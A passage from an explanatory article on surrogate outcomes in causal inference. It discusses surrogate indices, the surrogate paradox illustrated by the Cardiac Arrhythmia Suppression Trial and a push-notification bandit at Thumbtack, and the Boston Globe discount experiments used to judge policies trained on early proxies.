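In each row, the coefficient on the programme is close to the amount by which the index misses the direct estimate. This fits the paper's formula for the missed effect, in which almost all of the leftover difference between people with the same early outcome becomes error. The formula also implies that if a team can argue that this difference is at most c, the true effect lies within roughly c of the index. At six quarters the coefficient was no longer statistically significant, but a direct effect of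 up to 2 points is still plausible given its standard error of 0.8.

Comparability did worse. With six quarters of records, people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and characteristics, a statistically significant gap. The index still came close, and the paper's expression for the resulting bias suggests why:

comparability bias = E[ G(S, X) × (r(S, X) − e(X)) / (e(X)(1 − e(X))) ].

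G(S, X) is the gap between average Y in Riverside and in the historical file at the same S and X. As before, r is the probability that a person received the programme given S and X, and e is the probability given X alone. Because r averages to e, a gap that is the same at every level of S cancels. It makes the predictions equally less accurate in both groups and does not change the difference between them. Only a gap that varies with S biases the effect. The test measured the average gap, so neither failing nor passing it proves whether the index is biased. Without any assumption about comparability, the six-quarter data are consistent with an effect anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

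The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they already had the long-term results. A team using the index in place of those results could not check this. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes could use them. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports that, in the same trial, estimates of the effect for different kinds of people also improved as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12. That supports using longer records in this trial, but Prentice's point about particular comparisons makes it risky to apply the six-quarter rule to another programme.

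Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, shows the risk of substituting an early outcome for a later one. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, split its randomised trial into two halves at random, so that the halves were comparable by construction. They then hid the target in one half and the programme assignments in the other. The early outcomes were earnings and weeks employed in years two and three, and the target was weekly earnings in year four. The direct estimate was a gain of $15.30 a week, with a standard error of $5.49. The index based on the early outcomes gave $7.05, less than half the direct estimate.

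This may be because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while Job Corps trainees gave up early earnings to study. People may have low early earnings because they are investing in skills or because they have poor prospects, and the index does not distinguish the two. Hung and Chen attribute the error to unrecorded ability. In the regression test, the coefficient on the programme was $8.60, and it fell to about zero when they used a high-school equivalency certificate and English as a first language as indirect measures of ability. But the adjusted coefficient had a standard error of $9.47, too large to distinguish confounding from a direct effect.

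### Why a narrow interval proves little

The standard error of an index estimate measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. It does not account for any part of the effect that bypasses S. An early outcome that predicts Y poorly can even make the confidence interval narrower, because it gives people similar predictions, and averages of similar numbers vary little. In the extreme case, an early outcome unrelated to Y gives everyone the same prediction, so the estimated effect and its standard error are both zero.

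The Californian table follows this pattern, with the standard error rising as the estimate improves. In Job Corps, the index's standard error was a third smaller than the direct estimate's. Hung and Chen's corrected method came much closer, at $16.43, but its standard error was $7.92, larger than the standard error from waiting for the target.

Chen measured the problem in simulated experiments with 10,000 people. The index's 95% intervals contained the true effect 68% of the time when a fifth of the effect was direct, meaning it bypassed the early outcome, and never when three fifths or more was direct. More data makes direct effects easier to detect, but it also narrows the intervals, so even smaller direct effects can make them unreliable. With 10,000 people, direct effects of between 9% and 37% of the total were large enough to make the intervals unreliable but too small for Chen's diagnostic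 test to detect in most samples. With 100,000 people, the range was 3% to 16%.

### More early outcomes, more paths and more confounders

Athey and colleagues argue that a set of early outcomes is more likely to satisfy surrogacy than a single one. A school reform may raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss the effects through the other two. Several measures are also harder to manipulate than one. A misleading advertisement may attract clicks without making anyone want the product, but the time people then spend on the website can show that they aren't interested.

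However, each added early outcome may bring its own confounders. Margueritte and colleagues point out that randomising the action removes confounding between the action and the outcomes but not between one outcome and another. Adding early outcomes to block more paths may therefore open new ones.

Suppose an early job score, S₁ = A + v, carries the town's whole effect on later work. The service then adds attendance at optional workshops, S₂ = A + U, where U is motivation. The inland town runs more workshops, which do nothing for anyone's employment, but motivated people attend more of them and also work more later:

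Y = S₁ + U.

Suppose v and U each have a variance of 1 and the town is assigned by coin toss. The true effect of going inland is 1. An index using S₁ alone gives an estimated effect of exactly 1, with an R-squared of 0.56. Adding S₂ raises the R-squared to 0.93, but it also raises the estimated effect to 1.67, because the index counts the extra attendance inland as if it reflected extra motivation.

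In California, using 12 quarters of records instead of 1 clearly helped with surrogacy, reducing the coefficient on the programme from 5.2 points to −0.4. But the gap between Riverside and the other counties grew in size from 0.8 points to 1.5. Adding early outcomes is worthwhile when they are steps by which the action could affect Y. If they mainly reveal what kind of person someone is, it is better to measure them before the action and include them in X.

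### Training a proxy on effects

An index that includes X is awkward for a clinical trial. Regulators generally do not accept an endpoint that depends on characteristics patients had before treatment. Margueritte and colleagues therefore study "plug-in" surrogates, formulas f(S) that use only what happens after the action and that can replace Y directly in the analysis. Regressing Y on S is the common way to get such a formula, but traits in X that drive both outcomes bias it. They instead choose f to minimise

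E[ (τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X))² ],

where τ_Y(X) is the action's effect on Y for people with characteristics X, and τ_f(X) is its effect on f(S) for the same people.

Nobody has observed τ_Y(X), so their most successful method estimates it in stages. It uses records that contain Y to fit a surrogate index, and records that contain A to model how S responds to each action. It then simulates each person's early outcomes under both actions and picks the f whose change between the actions best matches the change in the index. In the simplest linear case, f keeps the early outcomes' weights from a regression that includes X, but drops X.

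In simulations of that linear case, the true average effect was 18.54. Ordinary regression of Y on S had an average error of 1.63, and the new method 0.03. The new method's advantage was smaller in real data from a trial of early support for premature babies, where S was development measures up to 24 months and Y was IQ at 36 months. The true effect was 6.47 IQ points, and the average error was 1.35 points for the new method and 1.98 for linear regression. The intervals were wide and overlapped, and every method tested would have led to the same favourable conclusion.

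The method corrects for recorded confounders, but it still assumes surrogacy and comparability. The two samples of babies were comparable because they were split at random. There are also some effects that no plug-in formula f(S) can capture. Suppose speakers and non-speakers of the local language have the same early outcomes in each town, but an early job leads to lasting work only for speakers. Then every f(S) shows the same effect for both groups. Such a formula can match the average effect on Y, but a placement service needs a proxy that ranks the towns as Y does within each group.

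## How a well-correlated proxy can point the wrong way

An index that captures only part of an effect can still lead to the right decision. In the Job Corps trial, the index estimate was less than half the direct estimate, but both were positive. An estimate with the wrong sign does more damage. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where an action improves the proxy and the proxy improves the target, yet the action worsens the target. They showed that this can happen even when the proxy meets several established definitions of a valid surrogate. A looser definition, now common, requires only that the proxy and the target correlate positively.

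In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways an action can raise a proxy that is positively correlated with the target and still lower the target. The action may affect the target directly, a hidden cause may drive both the proxy and the target, or the action may change the proxy in people for whom the proxy doesn't affect the target.

### A direct effect on the target

Suppose a coin toss assigns newcomers to a coastal or an inland town, and 50% of those on the coast and 60% of those inland have a job at day 90. An early job adds 6 months of work over the three years, so the higher early employment rate inland adds an average of 0.6 months per person. But inland employers offer fewer permanent posts, which reduces everyone's time in work there by 2 months, whether or not they had an early job. Going inland therefore reduces time in work by an average of 1.4 months. People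 with an early job still work 5.8 months more than people without one, so the correlation between early employment and total months worked does not reveal this loss.

The earlier example with an R-squared of 0.90 has the same structure. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with the target and still point the wrong way, even among people who received the same action. In one of its examples, the correlation within each action is β²/(β² + 4), where β is the influence of a background trait on both outcomes. The correlation is 0.96 at β = 10, but the action's effects on the proxy and the target have opposite signs for everybody, whatever β is.

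### A hidden cause of both outcomes

An unrecorded trait can make a harmful early outcome look helpful. Suppose taking an early job reduces later work by 3 months, because people who take one drop out of language classes. Suppose also that half of the newcomers are highly employable, but the data don't record this. Of the highly employable, 80% have an early job on the coast and 90% inland, and they later work 23 months if they had an early job and 26 if they didn't. Of the rest, 20% have an early job on the coast and 30% inland, and they later work 9 months if they had one and 12 if they didn't.

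Going inland gives an early job to an extra tenth of people in both groups, which reduces later work by 0.3 months per person on average. Yet people with an early job work 19.8 months on average, compared with 14.3 for people without one, because most early jobs go to the highly employable. This reversal occurs even though the town affects later work only through the early job (full mediation). The case meets only the looser definition of the paradox, since the early job itself does harm.

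### The wrong people

An action can also improve the proxy in people for whom it hardly matters and worsen it in people for whom it matters a lot. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a heart drug example that uses invented numbers, reproduced by Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The proxy is a normal heart rhythm and the target is survival. The drug affects survival only through rhythm, and a hidden trait divides the patients into two groups. The effects are in percentage points.

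| | Drug's effect on normal rhythm | Effect of normal rhythm on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of patients | −19 | +98 | −18.6 |
| 70% of patients | +97 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Everyone | +62.2 | +30.1 | −4.9 |

On average, the drug makes a normal rhythm more likely, and a normal rhythm makes survival more likely. If half of the patients take the drug, 98.6% of those with a normal rhythm survive, compared with 89.1% of the others. Multiplying the two average effects predicts that the drug raises survival by 18.7 percentage points. Yin and colleagues note that this calculation would be correct if no hidden trait influenced both rhythm and survival.

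If doctors could record the trait, a rule trained on rhythm would withhold the drug from the 30% of patients whose rhythm it worsens, and survival would rise by about 0.7 points overall.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The invented numbers are based on a real episode. Many people have extra, premature heartbeats after a heart attack. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that these beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. Drugs that suppress them therefore seemed likely to save lives. American regulators had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for more serious rhythm problems, but doctors also prescribed them widely for benign premature beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people were taking them.

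The trial tested whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited patients who, after a heart attack, had at least six premature beats per hour but few or no symptoms. They first gave 2,309 patients the drugs and monitored their heartbeats. In 1,727 (75%), one of three drugs suppressed the beats. Only these patients were randomised between their drug and a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded well on the proxy.

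Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

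A direct effect is the most natural explanation. Maloney describes how a drug of this kind can turn harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fibrillate when its blood supply fails. Such a drug could suppress the premature beats on a recording and still kill the patient through one of these effects.

A hidden cause probably contributed: damaged heart muscle can produce premature beats and also lead to death, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. That would explain why the drugs brought no benefit, but not why they caused extra deaths, unless suppressing the beats was itself harmful. *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that, within the trial's placebo group, patients with more premature beats were no more likely to die or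 suffer a cardiac arrest. With only 26 such events, the analysis could easily have missed a real link. In the drug group, mortality did rise with the number of beats, so the drugs may have been most dangerous for the patients who seemed to need them most.

Chen and colleagues' version of the "wrong people" route fits the trial less well. In their example, the drug worsens the rhythm of 30% of patients, but the trial excluded anyone whose beats the drugs had failed to suppress. The drugs may still have provoked dangerous rhythms later in a vulnerable minority. Maloney concluded that the trial's data did not establish why more patients died.

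Maloney also mentions that beta blockers improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing premature beats. A policy trained on premature beats could therefore have missed beta blockers, as well as choosing two drugs that killed patients.

### Push notifications at Thumbtack

The same reversal can occur when software chooses the action. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Lee, Dash and colleagues, studies a system at the online marketplace Thumbtack that chooses which push notification to send each user. The system is a contextual bandit, a policy that keeps learning from the results of its own choices. The company wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days. Those results took too long to arrive for training, so the system learned from a same-day signal.

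The researchers first simulated five messages with known conversion rates, spread evenly from 10% to 30%. The target was conversion, and the proxy was conversion plus noise plus a bonus for each message, with the largest bonus going to the worst message. Across users, the proxy and the target had a rank correlation of +0.77. Rank correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores the distances between them. Across messages, the rank correlation between average proxy and average target was −1.0, because the bonuses had exactly reversed the order.

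A policy trained on this proxy sent everyone the worst message. Its conversion rate was 10%, compared with 20% from choosing at random and 30% from the best message. In a control version, the bonuses favoured the better messages. The correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, but the correlation across messages was +1.0 and the policy chose the best message.

The researchers designed the bonuses to cause a reversal, so the simulation shows that one is possible, but not how common it is. Their second test used public data on forests, with no bonus added by hand. The policy had to name which of seven types of tree cover grew on a plot of land. The target was whether its answer was correct, and the proxy was the confidence of a classifier trained to recognise the types.

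Some types are rare, and a common remedy is to give rare examples more weight in training. The researchers weighted each type by its inverse frequency raised to a power γ, so a type ten times rarer than another gets 10 times the weight at γ = 1 and 10,000 times at γ = 4. As γ rose from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy across the seven types fell from +1.0 to +0.64, +0.21, −0.14 and −0.82. Compared with always naming the most common type, the policy was 50% more accurate with no reweighting (γ = 0), 27% less accurate at γ = 2 and 83% less accurate at γ = 4.

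The correlation across individual plots was still positive at γ = 2 (+0.32) and γ = 3 (+0.05), so it did not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that only the comparison across actions detects it. But that comparison was also positive (+0.21) at γ = 2, when the policy was already doing worse than a constant guess, and turned negative only at γ = 3. The two rankings still largely agreed at γ = 1, the usual form of reweighting, so the reversal required much heavier weights than most modellers would use.

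In the deployed system, the same-day signal correlated positively with conversions across users. Across the five messages, however, the rank correlation was about −0.8, so the signal tended to be highest for the messages that converted worst. Measuring the signal over a longer window made this correlation positive.

Five messages are too few to establish that the two rankings are negatively correlated. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would still occur about 7% of the time (in 8 of the 120 possible orders). That calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the averages. Lee and colleagues report a wide confidence interval and describe the deployment as an anecdote. The deployment involved only one company and one split of the data into earlier and later periods.

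A later deployment gave some support. The team fixed its analysis in advance, then ran a new test with five messages, assigning them at random to a tenth of the traffic. A one-day signal would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, though the 25-day ranking was uncertain because the messages performed so similarly. The policy trained on the newly chosen signal produced no overall business gain, which the team attributes to this similarity. The team did not randomise users between the old signal and the new one, so it has no direct evidence that the change increased conversions.

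### Comparing averages by action

The check that Lee and colleagues recommend takes three steps:

1. Take past data in which chance decided who received which action.
2. For each action, calculate the average proxy and the average target.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of averages, and reject the proxy if it is clearly negative.

Without random assignment, an action's average outcomes partly reflect who received it. A positive result justifies only a live test of the proxy, and the researchers advise repeating the check periodically in case the relationship changes. They set no numerical threshold because, they argue, a handful of actions could not support one.

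With two towns, the rank correlation can only be +1 or −1, so a placement service would do better to compare the difference in average S with the difference in average Y and report a confidence interval for each. In the example with an R-squared of 0.90, those differences are +1 and −1, so a large enough sample would show the reversal. Like prediction-powered inference, this comparison requires some recorded target outcomes for every action.

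A weak positive correlation across actions means little. Each action's average early and later outcomes come from the same people, so an action that happens to reach unusually keen users will score high on both. When the actions barely differ, this sampling noise pulls the correlation across actions towards the correlation across people, which is usually positive. Thumbtack's negative result is therefore a little harder to dismiss as chance.

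Averages can also hide the differences between users that a personalised policy is meant to exploit. In another of Lee and colleagues' simulations, each of five messages was best for a fifth of users, who converted 40% of the time when they received it and 15% of the time otherwise. Every message therefore averaged 20%, so the averages could not be used to rank them, but a policy that matched messages to users doubled conversions to 40%. A team can repeat the comparison within groups, such as speakers and non-speakers of the local language, though each group needs enough people to give reliable averages.

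### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, which it credits to Parast and colleagues (2024), that together rule out a reversal of the average effect:

1. Under each action, people with a higher S are more likely to exceed any given level of Y.
2. The action makes people at least as likely to exceed every level of S.
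3. Among people with the same S, those who received the action are at least as likely to exceed any given level of Y.

To see why they suffice, write m₁(s) and m₀(s) for the average Y among people with early outcome s under A = 1 and A = 0. Then

E[Y(1)] = E[m₁(S(1))] ≥ E[m₀(S(1))] ≥ E[m₀(S(0))] = E[Y(0)].

The first inequality follows from condition 3, and the second from conditions 1 and 2.

Condition 2 requires more than a higher average S. Suppose S is weekly hours of work, and going inland raises hours from 20 to 60 for a tenth of people and cuts them from 20 to zero for another tenth. Average hours rise by 2, but lasting employment falls if it depends only on having some job at the start.

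Condition 3 is a one-sided version of surrogacy. It allows people who received the action to have better prospects than others with the same early outcome, but not worse. It fails in all three examples above. In the heart-drug example, 97% of untreated patients with an abnormal rhythm survive, compared with 10% of treated ones, because nearly all the treated patients whose rhythm is still abnormal belong to the group for whom that is fatal. As with the regression test for surrogacy, the data needed to check the condition would already show the action's effect on Y. For a new action, the belief that the condition holds has to rest on knowledge of how the action works.

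Yin and colleagues offer a criterion that needs less data. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, and in its basic form it assumes that the action affects Y only through S. The analyst needs Y only for untreated people from an earlier study, but must also know the average causal effect of S on Y. A positive effect is not enough. One sufficient condition is that it exceeds

P(S = 0 | treated) + P(S = 1 and Y = 1 | untreated).

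In the heart-drug example, the effect of normal rhythm on survival is 0.30, which is below this threshold of 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37, so the criterion correctly does not rule out harm. Yin and colleagues also give a second threshold, which is higher in this example. When the effect exceeds neither threshold, some hidden pattern consistent with the same data would produce the paradox. In practice, the hard part is learning the causal effect of S on Y.

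Other statisticians estimate the risk rather than trying to rule it out. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers an earlier study that recorded both the proxy S and the later outcome Y, and a new study that recorded only S. The method generates many possible relationships between S and Y for the new study and calculates how often they imply a harmful effect on Y. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the idea to several past trials, with weaker assumptions about how closely the new study must resemble them. The resulting probability depends on how far the analyst lets the relationship vary, and the relationship for a drug that kills through a mechanism none of the earlier treatments shared could fall outside that range.

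## What a proxy must get right to choose actions well

A placement service only needs to know which town is better for a newcomer, not how many months of work each town adds. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give the example of a firm that sends a customer an offer only if it raises the probability of a purchase by at least 1%. If the true increase for a customer is 3%, an estimate of 10% leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.9% leads to the wrong one even though it is closer to the truth.

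A service that picks the proxy with the most accurate effect estimates can therefore end up with the worse rule. The table compares the effects of going inland, in months, that two surrogate indices predict in the two-town example.

| | True effect | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers (half of newcomers) | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Others | −4 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Mean squared error | | 18.6 | 13.0 |
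| Regret of the resulting rule | | 0 | 2 |

Index 1 badly underestimates both effects, but assigning people by it still places speakers inland and the others on the coast, which is the best rule. Index 2 is more accurate on average, but using it places everyone inland.

### Why the right sign is enough

Yang and colleagues worked out what a surrogate index must get right if its only job is to choose actions. With τ_Y(X) again standing for the action's effect on the target among people with characteristics X, the value of a rule π is

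V(π; Y) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) × τ_Y(X)].

Suppose actions are assigned at random among people with the same X, and surrogacy and comparability both hold. Then, for every X, the average index under each action equals the average Y. Every rule therefore has the same value on the index as on Y, so the same rule is best for both. The service also learns how many months that rule would gain.

Choosing the rule requires less, because the best rule depends only on whether τ_Y(X) is positive or negative, not on its size. If τ_I(X) is the effect on the index, the index leads to the best rule whenever

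sign of τ_I(X) = sign of τ_Y(X), for every X.

Yang and colleagues call this sign preservation, and it can replace both surrogacy and comparability. With more than two actions, they require it for every pair, although it would be enough for the index and the target to agree on the best action.

A service that relies on sign preservation alone cannot tell how much its rule improves outcomes. Index 1 leads to the right rule, but it predicts a gain of half a month per person over sending everyone to the coast, when the true gain is 3 months. A service that used this prediction to decide whether the rule justified its running costs might wrongly abandon it.

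The condition is also harder to meet when actions differ in cost. If the cost of an inland placement equals the value of 2 months of work, the service should use it only where τ_Y(X) exceeds 2. An effect on an index measured in months can be compared with 2 directly, but it must now fall on the same side of 2 as τ_Y(X), rather than the same side of zero. An effect on early employment is in percentage points, so the service would first have to find the equivalent cut-off, which may not exist.

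Sign preservation is a condition on the effects themselves, so it is hard to judge from knowing how the action works. Yang and colleagues suggest considering how the effects are likely to be distributed. If an action has a small cost and either helps a person a lot or does nothing, few effects lie near zero and a moderate bias changes few signs. Discounts are a less favourable case, because a discount given to a subscriber who would have stayed anyway loses money, and the amount depends on how long the subscriber stays.

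When records contain less information, smaller errors in the index can change decisions. If the service records language, the index can be wrong by almost 4 months for non-speakers and almost 6 months for speakers without changing a decision. If language isn't recorded, the service sees only the overall effect of +1 month, and an error of slightly more than a month reverses the decision for everyone.

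These results concern a single decision per person. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) considers policies that make repeated decisions, as in a course of treatment. It estimates the long-term value of a new treatment policy from a short period of data, assuming that patients with the same early record have the same prospects under the new policy as under the old one. In simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, its estimates could be accurate even when that assumption failed.

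### What a wrong sign costs

When the index and the target disagree about the sign, the person loses the full effect of the better action. With two actions, the regret is therefore

regret = E[ |τ_Y(X)| × 1{the signs of τ_I(X) and τ_Y(X) differ} ],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. Index 2 has the wrong sign for half of the newcomers, who lose 4 months each, so its regret is 2 months per person.

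Small biases do limited damage because they can reverse only small effects. If the index's estimate of the effect is never off by more than a month, it can have the wrong sign only for people whose true effect is a month or less, and each of them loses at most a month. If they make up a fifth of newcomers, the regret is at most 0.2 months per newcomer.

R-squared can also set a limit on regret, provided comparability holds. Yang and colleagues start from the largest effect that the early outcome could miss, B(X), and show that

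regret ≤ E[ max(0, B(X) − |τ_I(X)|) ].

For an R-squared of 0.90 within each language group, the earlier calculation put B at no more than 7.6 months. If the index predicts an effect of 5 months for everyone, a true effect with the opposite sign can be no larger than 2.6 months, so the regret is at most 2.6 months per person. This bound is of little use in the two-town example, because a service with no data could send everyone inland and lose only 2 months.

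Since regret depends on decisions, a service can also train its model on decisions directly. Fernández-Loría and Provost describe how to do this with classification. The model predicts which action is better for each person, and mistakes count for more when the actions' outcomes differ more. Yang and colleagues trained their policies this way.

### When there are not enough places

A proxy that gets only the sign of the action's effect right is enough only if everyone who would benefit can receive the action. Suppose two newcomers, Amina and Boris, apply for a job-search course with one free place.

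| | Effect on the early outcome | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 3 | 1 |
| Boris | 2 | 4 |

The course helps both of them on both measures, so its effects on the two outcomes have the same sign. With two places, a rule trained on the early outcome would enrol both and lose nothing. With one place, the same rule would pick Amina and gain 1 on the later outcome, while picking Boris would gain 4 and tossing a coin would gain 2.5 on average. Xu and colleagues give a general version of this example, in which everyone benefits but the people who gain most on the proxy gain least on the target. If only half the population can be treated, a rule trained on the proxy treats the half that gains less on the target.

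With limited places, the proxy must put people in the right order. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, separate three things a score might get right:

- Effect estimation: the score equals the effect.
- Effect ordering: a person with a higher score has a larger effect.
- Effect classification: some cut-off on the score separates people with effects above a chosen level from everyone else.

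A proxy that ranks people correctly also classifies them correctly at every cutoff. But a service with a fixed number of places needs correct classification at only one cutoff, because ranking mistakes within the group that gets places, or within the group that doesn't, have no effect on who is served.

A proxy can rank people correctly and still get the signs of their effects wrong. Suppose a course's effects on two people are 5 and 3 for the early outcome, but 1 and −2 for the target outcome. A rule based on the early effects would choose the right person for a single place, but with two places it would also enrol the person whom the course harms. The order matters when there are too few places for everyone who would benefit, and the signs matter when there are places to spare.

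When people take up different amounts of a budget, the relative sizes of a proxy's effects matter as well as their signs and order. Suppose a town has two places left, and the candidates are a couple who would gain 5 months between them and two single people who would gain 3 and 1. The couple should get the places, because 5 is more than 3 + 1. If the effects on the proxy are 5, 4 and 3, the order is the same, but choosing by the proxy would give the places to the single people, because 4 + 3 is more than 5. This problem can arise in refugee placement, since agencies place whole families in towns with limited capacity.

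### Why early and late effects may rank people differently

Fernández-Loría and Loría give conditions under which a proxy ranks people correctly without meeting Prentice's criterion. A single characteristic must explain how the effects on the proxy and on the later outcome vary between people, and both effects must rise or fall together as it changes. Their example is a scarce vaccine against a new respiratory disease, where officials have data on short-term survival but also care about lasting complications. The vaccine may prevent complications in people who would have survived anyway, so survival doesn't meet the criterion. But if the people whose survival it improves most are also those whose long-term health it protects most, ranking patients by the effect on survival still gives doses to the right people.

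The second condition can fail for yes-or-no outcomes even when the action influences everyone equally. Fernández-Loría and Loría model a nudge that makes a choice more attractive by the same amount for everyone. The size of its effect still depends on how likely each person was to say yes without it, because the nudge changes few decisions among people who were almost certain either way and the most among those close to undecided.

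The same arithmetic can reverse the order between an early and a late outcome. Suppose going inland multiplies everyone's odds of having a job by 1.65, both at day 90 and in year three.

| | Job at day 90 | Job in year three |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 50% → 62% | 90% → 94% |
| Inexperienced workers | 5% → 8% | 50% → 62% |

At day 90, the experienced workers gain 12 percentage points and the inexperienced ones 3. By year three, the gains are 4 and 12 points. Both groups benefit at both times, but if a service with few inland places relied on the day-90 gains, it would give those places to the experienced workers, who benefit less by year three. This can happen without a direct effect or a hidden trait.

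The problem is smaller when everyone starts from a low probability. Fernández-Loría and Loría argue that this is why advertisers often do well by targeting the people most likely to buy. When even the most likely buyers have purchase rates below 10%, the people with the highest rates also tend to respond most to an advertisement.

Some methods learn the order directly. *Rank-Learner* compares people in pairs to learn whose effect is larger, without first estimating each effect, and argues that ranking is easier than precise estimation. But a ranking method trained on the early outcome still ranks people by early effects, so it can't correct a reversal like the one in the table.

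### The Boston Globe experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the index on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, which could discount as many subscriptions as it liked. In the first experiment, in August 2018, the newspaper cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Every subscriber had some chance of getting the discount, and those with a higher predicted risk of cancelling had a higher chance.

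The early outcomes were six months of revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. The researchers used older records to predict three-year revenue from these outcomes, then trained a policy on the predictions. The policy would have discounted 21% of subscriptions. Based on the index, it would have raised three-year revenue by an average of $40 per subscriber compared with offering no discounts (95% interval $10 to $75).

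The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and assigned 5,688 of them to one of six offers, including a thank-you email, a gift card and discounts of various sizes. The newspaper used the first experiment's policy to guide who received an offer, but added some randomness so that it could keep learning. The policy trained on the new results had a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber over three years ($12 to $50). The paper's total of $4–5 million is the sum of the predicted gains from the two experiments if the policies were applied to all those subscribers, not a measured increase in revenue.

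Eighteen months after the first experiment, the researchers checked the method against actual revenue by repeating the analysis with 18-month revenue as the target.

| Comparison on actual 18-month revenue | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the index, against no discounts | Better, unless the index used only the first month |
| Policy trained on raw revenue from the first one to six months, against no discounts | No detectable difference |
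| Policy trained on the six-month index, against policy trained on 18-month revenue | −$8 per subscriber (95% interval −$24 to $5); same decision for 72% of subscribers |
| Policy trained on the index, against policy trained on raw early revenue | Not reported |

The −$8 is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of up to $24. Yang and colleagues write in the published abstract that they "rule out large losses from relying on surrogates". Whether $24 is large depends on the policy's gain, which was predicted to be $40 over a period twice as long. The data therefore can't rule out a loss that would cancel much of the benefit.

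The comparison had little statistical power. The researchers evaluated the policies on a fifth of the data, which would contain only about 160 discounted subscribers. Their simulations before the experiment suggested that it could reliably detect the discount's effect only if it cut cancellations by more than 20%. A difference between two targeting policies is harder to detect. The interval also comes from resampling only the evaluation data, so it doesn't reflect how much the policies would have changed with a different set of discounts.

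Agreement on 72% of subscribers is weak evidence that the two policies choose alike. The three-year policy discounted 21% of subscriptions. Two policies that each discounted that share at random would agree on 67% of subscribers, and a policy that discounted none would agree with either of them on 79%. The $8 difference comes entirely from the 28% of subscribers on whom the policies disagree, so it averages about $29 per subscriber in that group, with an interval from a loss of $86 to a gain of $18.

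### Did the index beat early revenue?

The published abstract also says that the index approach "outperforms a policy learned on short-term proxies". The reported evidence is indirect. The index policy detectably beat giving no discounts and the short-term proxy policy did not, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two policies. If the estimated gains were $12 and $8, each with a margin of error of $10, only the $12 gain would be statistically significant, but the $4 difference could easily be chance.

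There is still good reason to expect raw early revenue to mislead here. The discount costs the newspaper $15.52 for each subscriber who would have stayed at full price. Suppose that, of every 100 subscribers who get the discount, it also retains 5 who would otherwise have left when it ended, and that they keep paying $6.93 a week. After six months, they have paid full price for 18 weeks, bringing in $6.24 per discounted subscriber, so the discount has lost about $9. After 18 months, they have paid it for 70 weeks, bringing in $24.26, so the discount has gained about $9.

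Raw six-month revenue would then have the wrong sign for these subscribers. An index can avoid this error because, in the older records, people still subscribed at six months were likely to keep paying. The one-month index failed, which fits this explanation, because at one month the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

The experiment therefore supports using an index with several months of records over giving no discounts, at least for price discounts at this newspaper. It does not settle how much revenue the newspaper would lose by not waiting for the target outcome. The case against using raw early revenue rests more on the arithmetic of discounts than on the measured comparison.

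### Why the target itself can be a poor thing to train on

A policy trained on 18-month revenue isn't necessarily the best at raising that revenue, because it too has to learn from noisy results. Dean Eckles, who co-wrote the study, illustrates the problem in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *new methods improve customer targeting business outcomes* with a clinical trial that counts deaths from any cause over five years, where much of the variation may have nothing to do with the treatment.

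*Doing More with Less* shows, in theory, in simulations and in a marketing application, that training on the long-term outcome can fail to improve long-term results. The risk is greatest when the outcome is a sum of repeated actions, such as purchases, because unexplained differences between customers accumulate. In the marketing application, policies trained on short-term signals produced significantly better long-run targeting than policies trained on the long-term outcome. The paper's preferred index separately predicts when a customer will make their last purchase and how intensively they will buy until then.

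Suppose an action adds 3 units of revenue in the first three months and nothing afterwards, and every month adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The noise in total revenue has a variance of 3 after three months and 36 after three years. The action's effect on the total is the same at both times, but estimating it with the same precision takes 12 times as many people if we use the three-year total.

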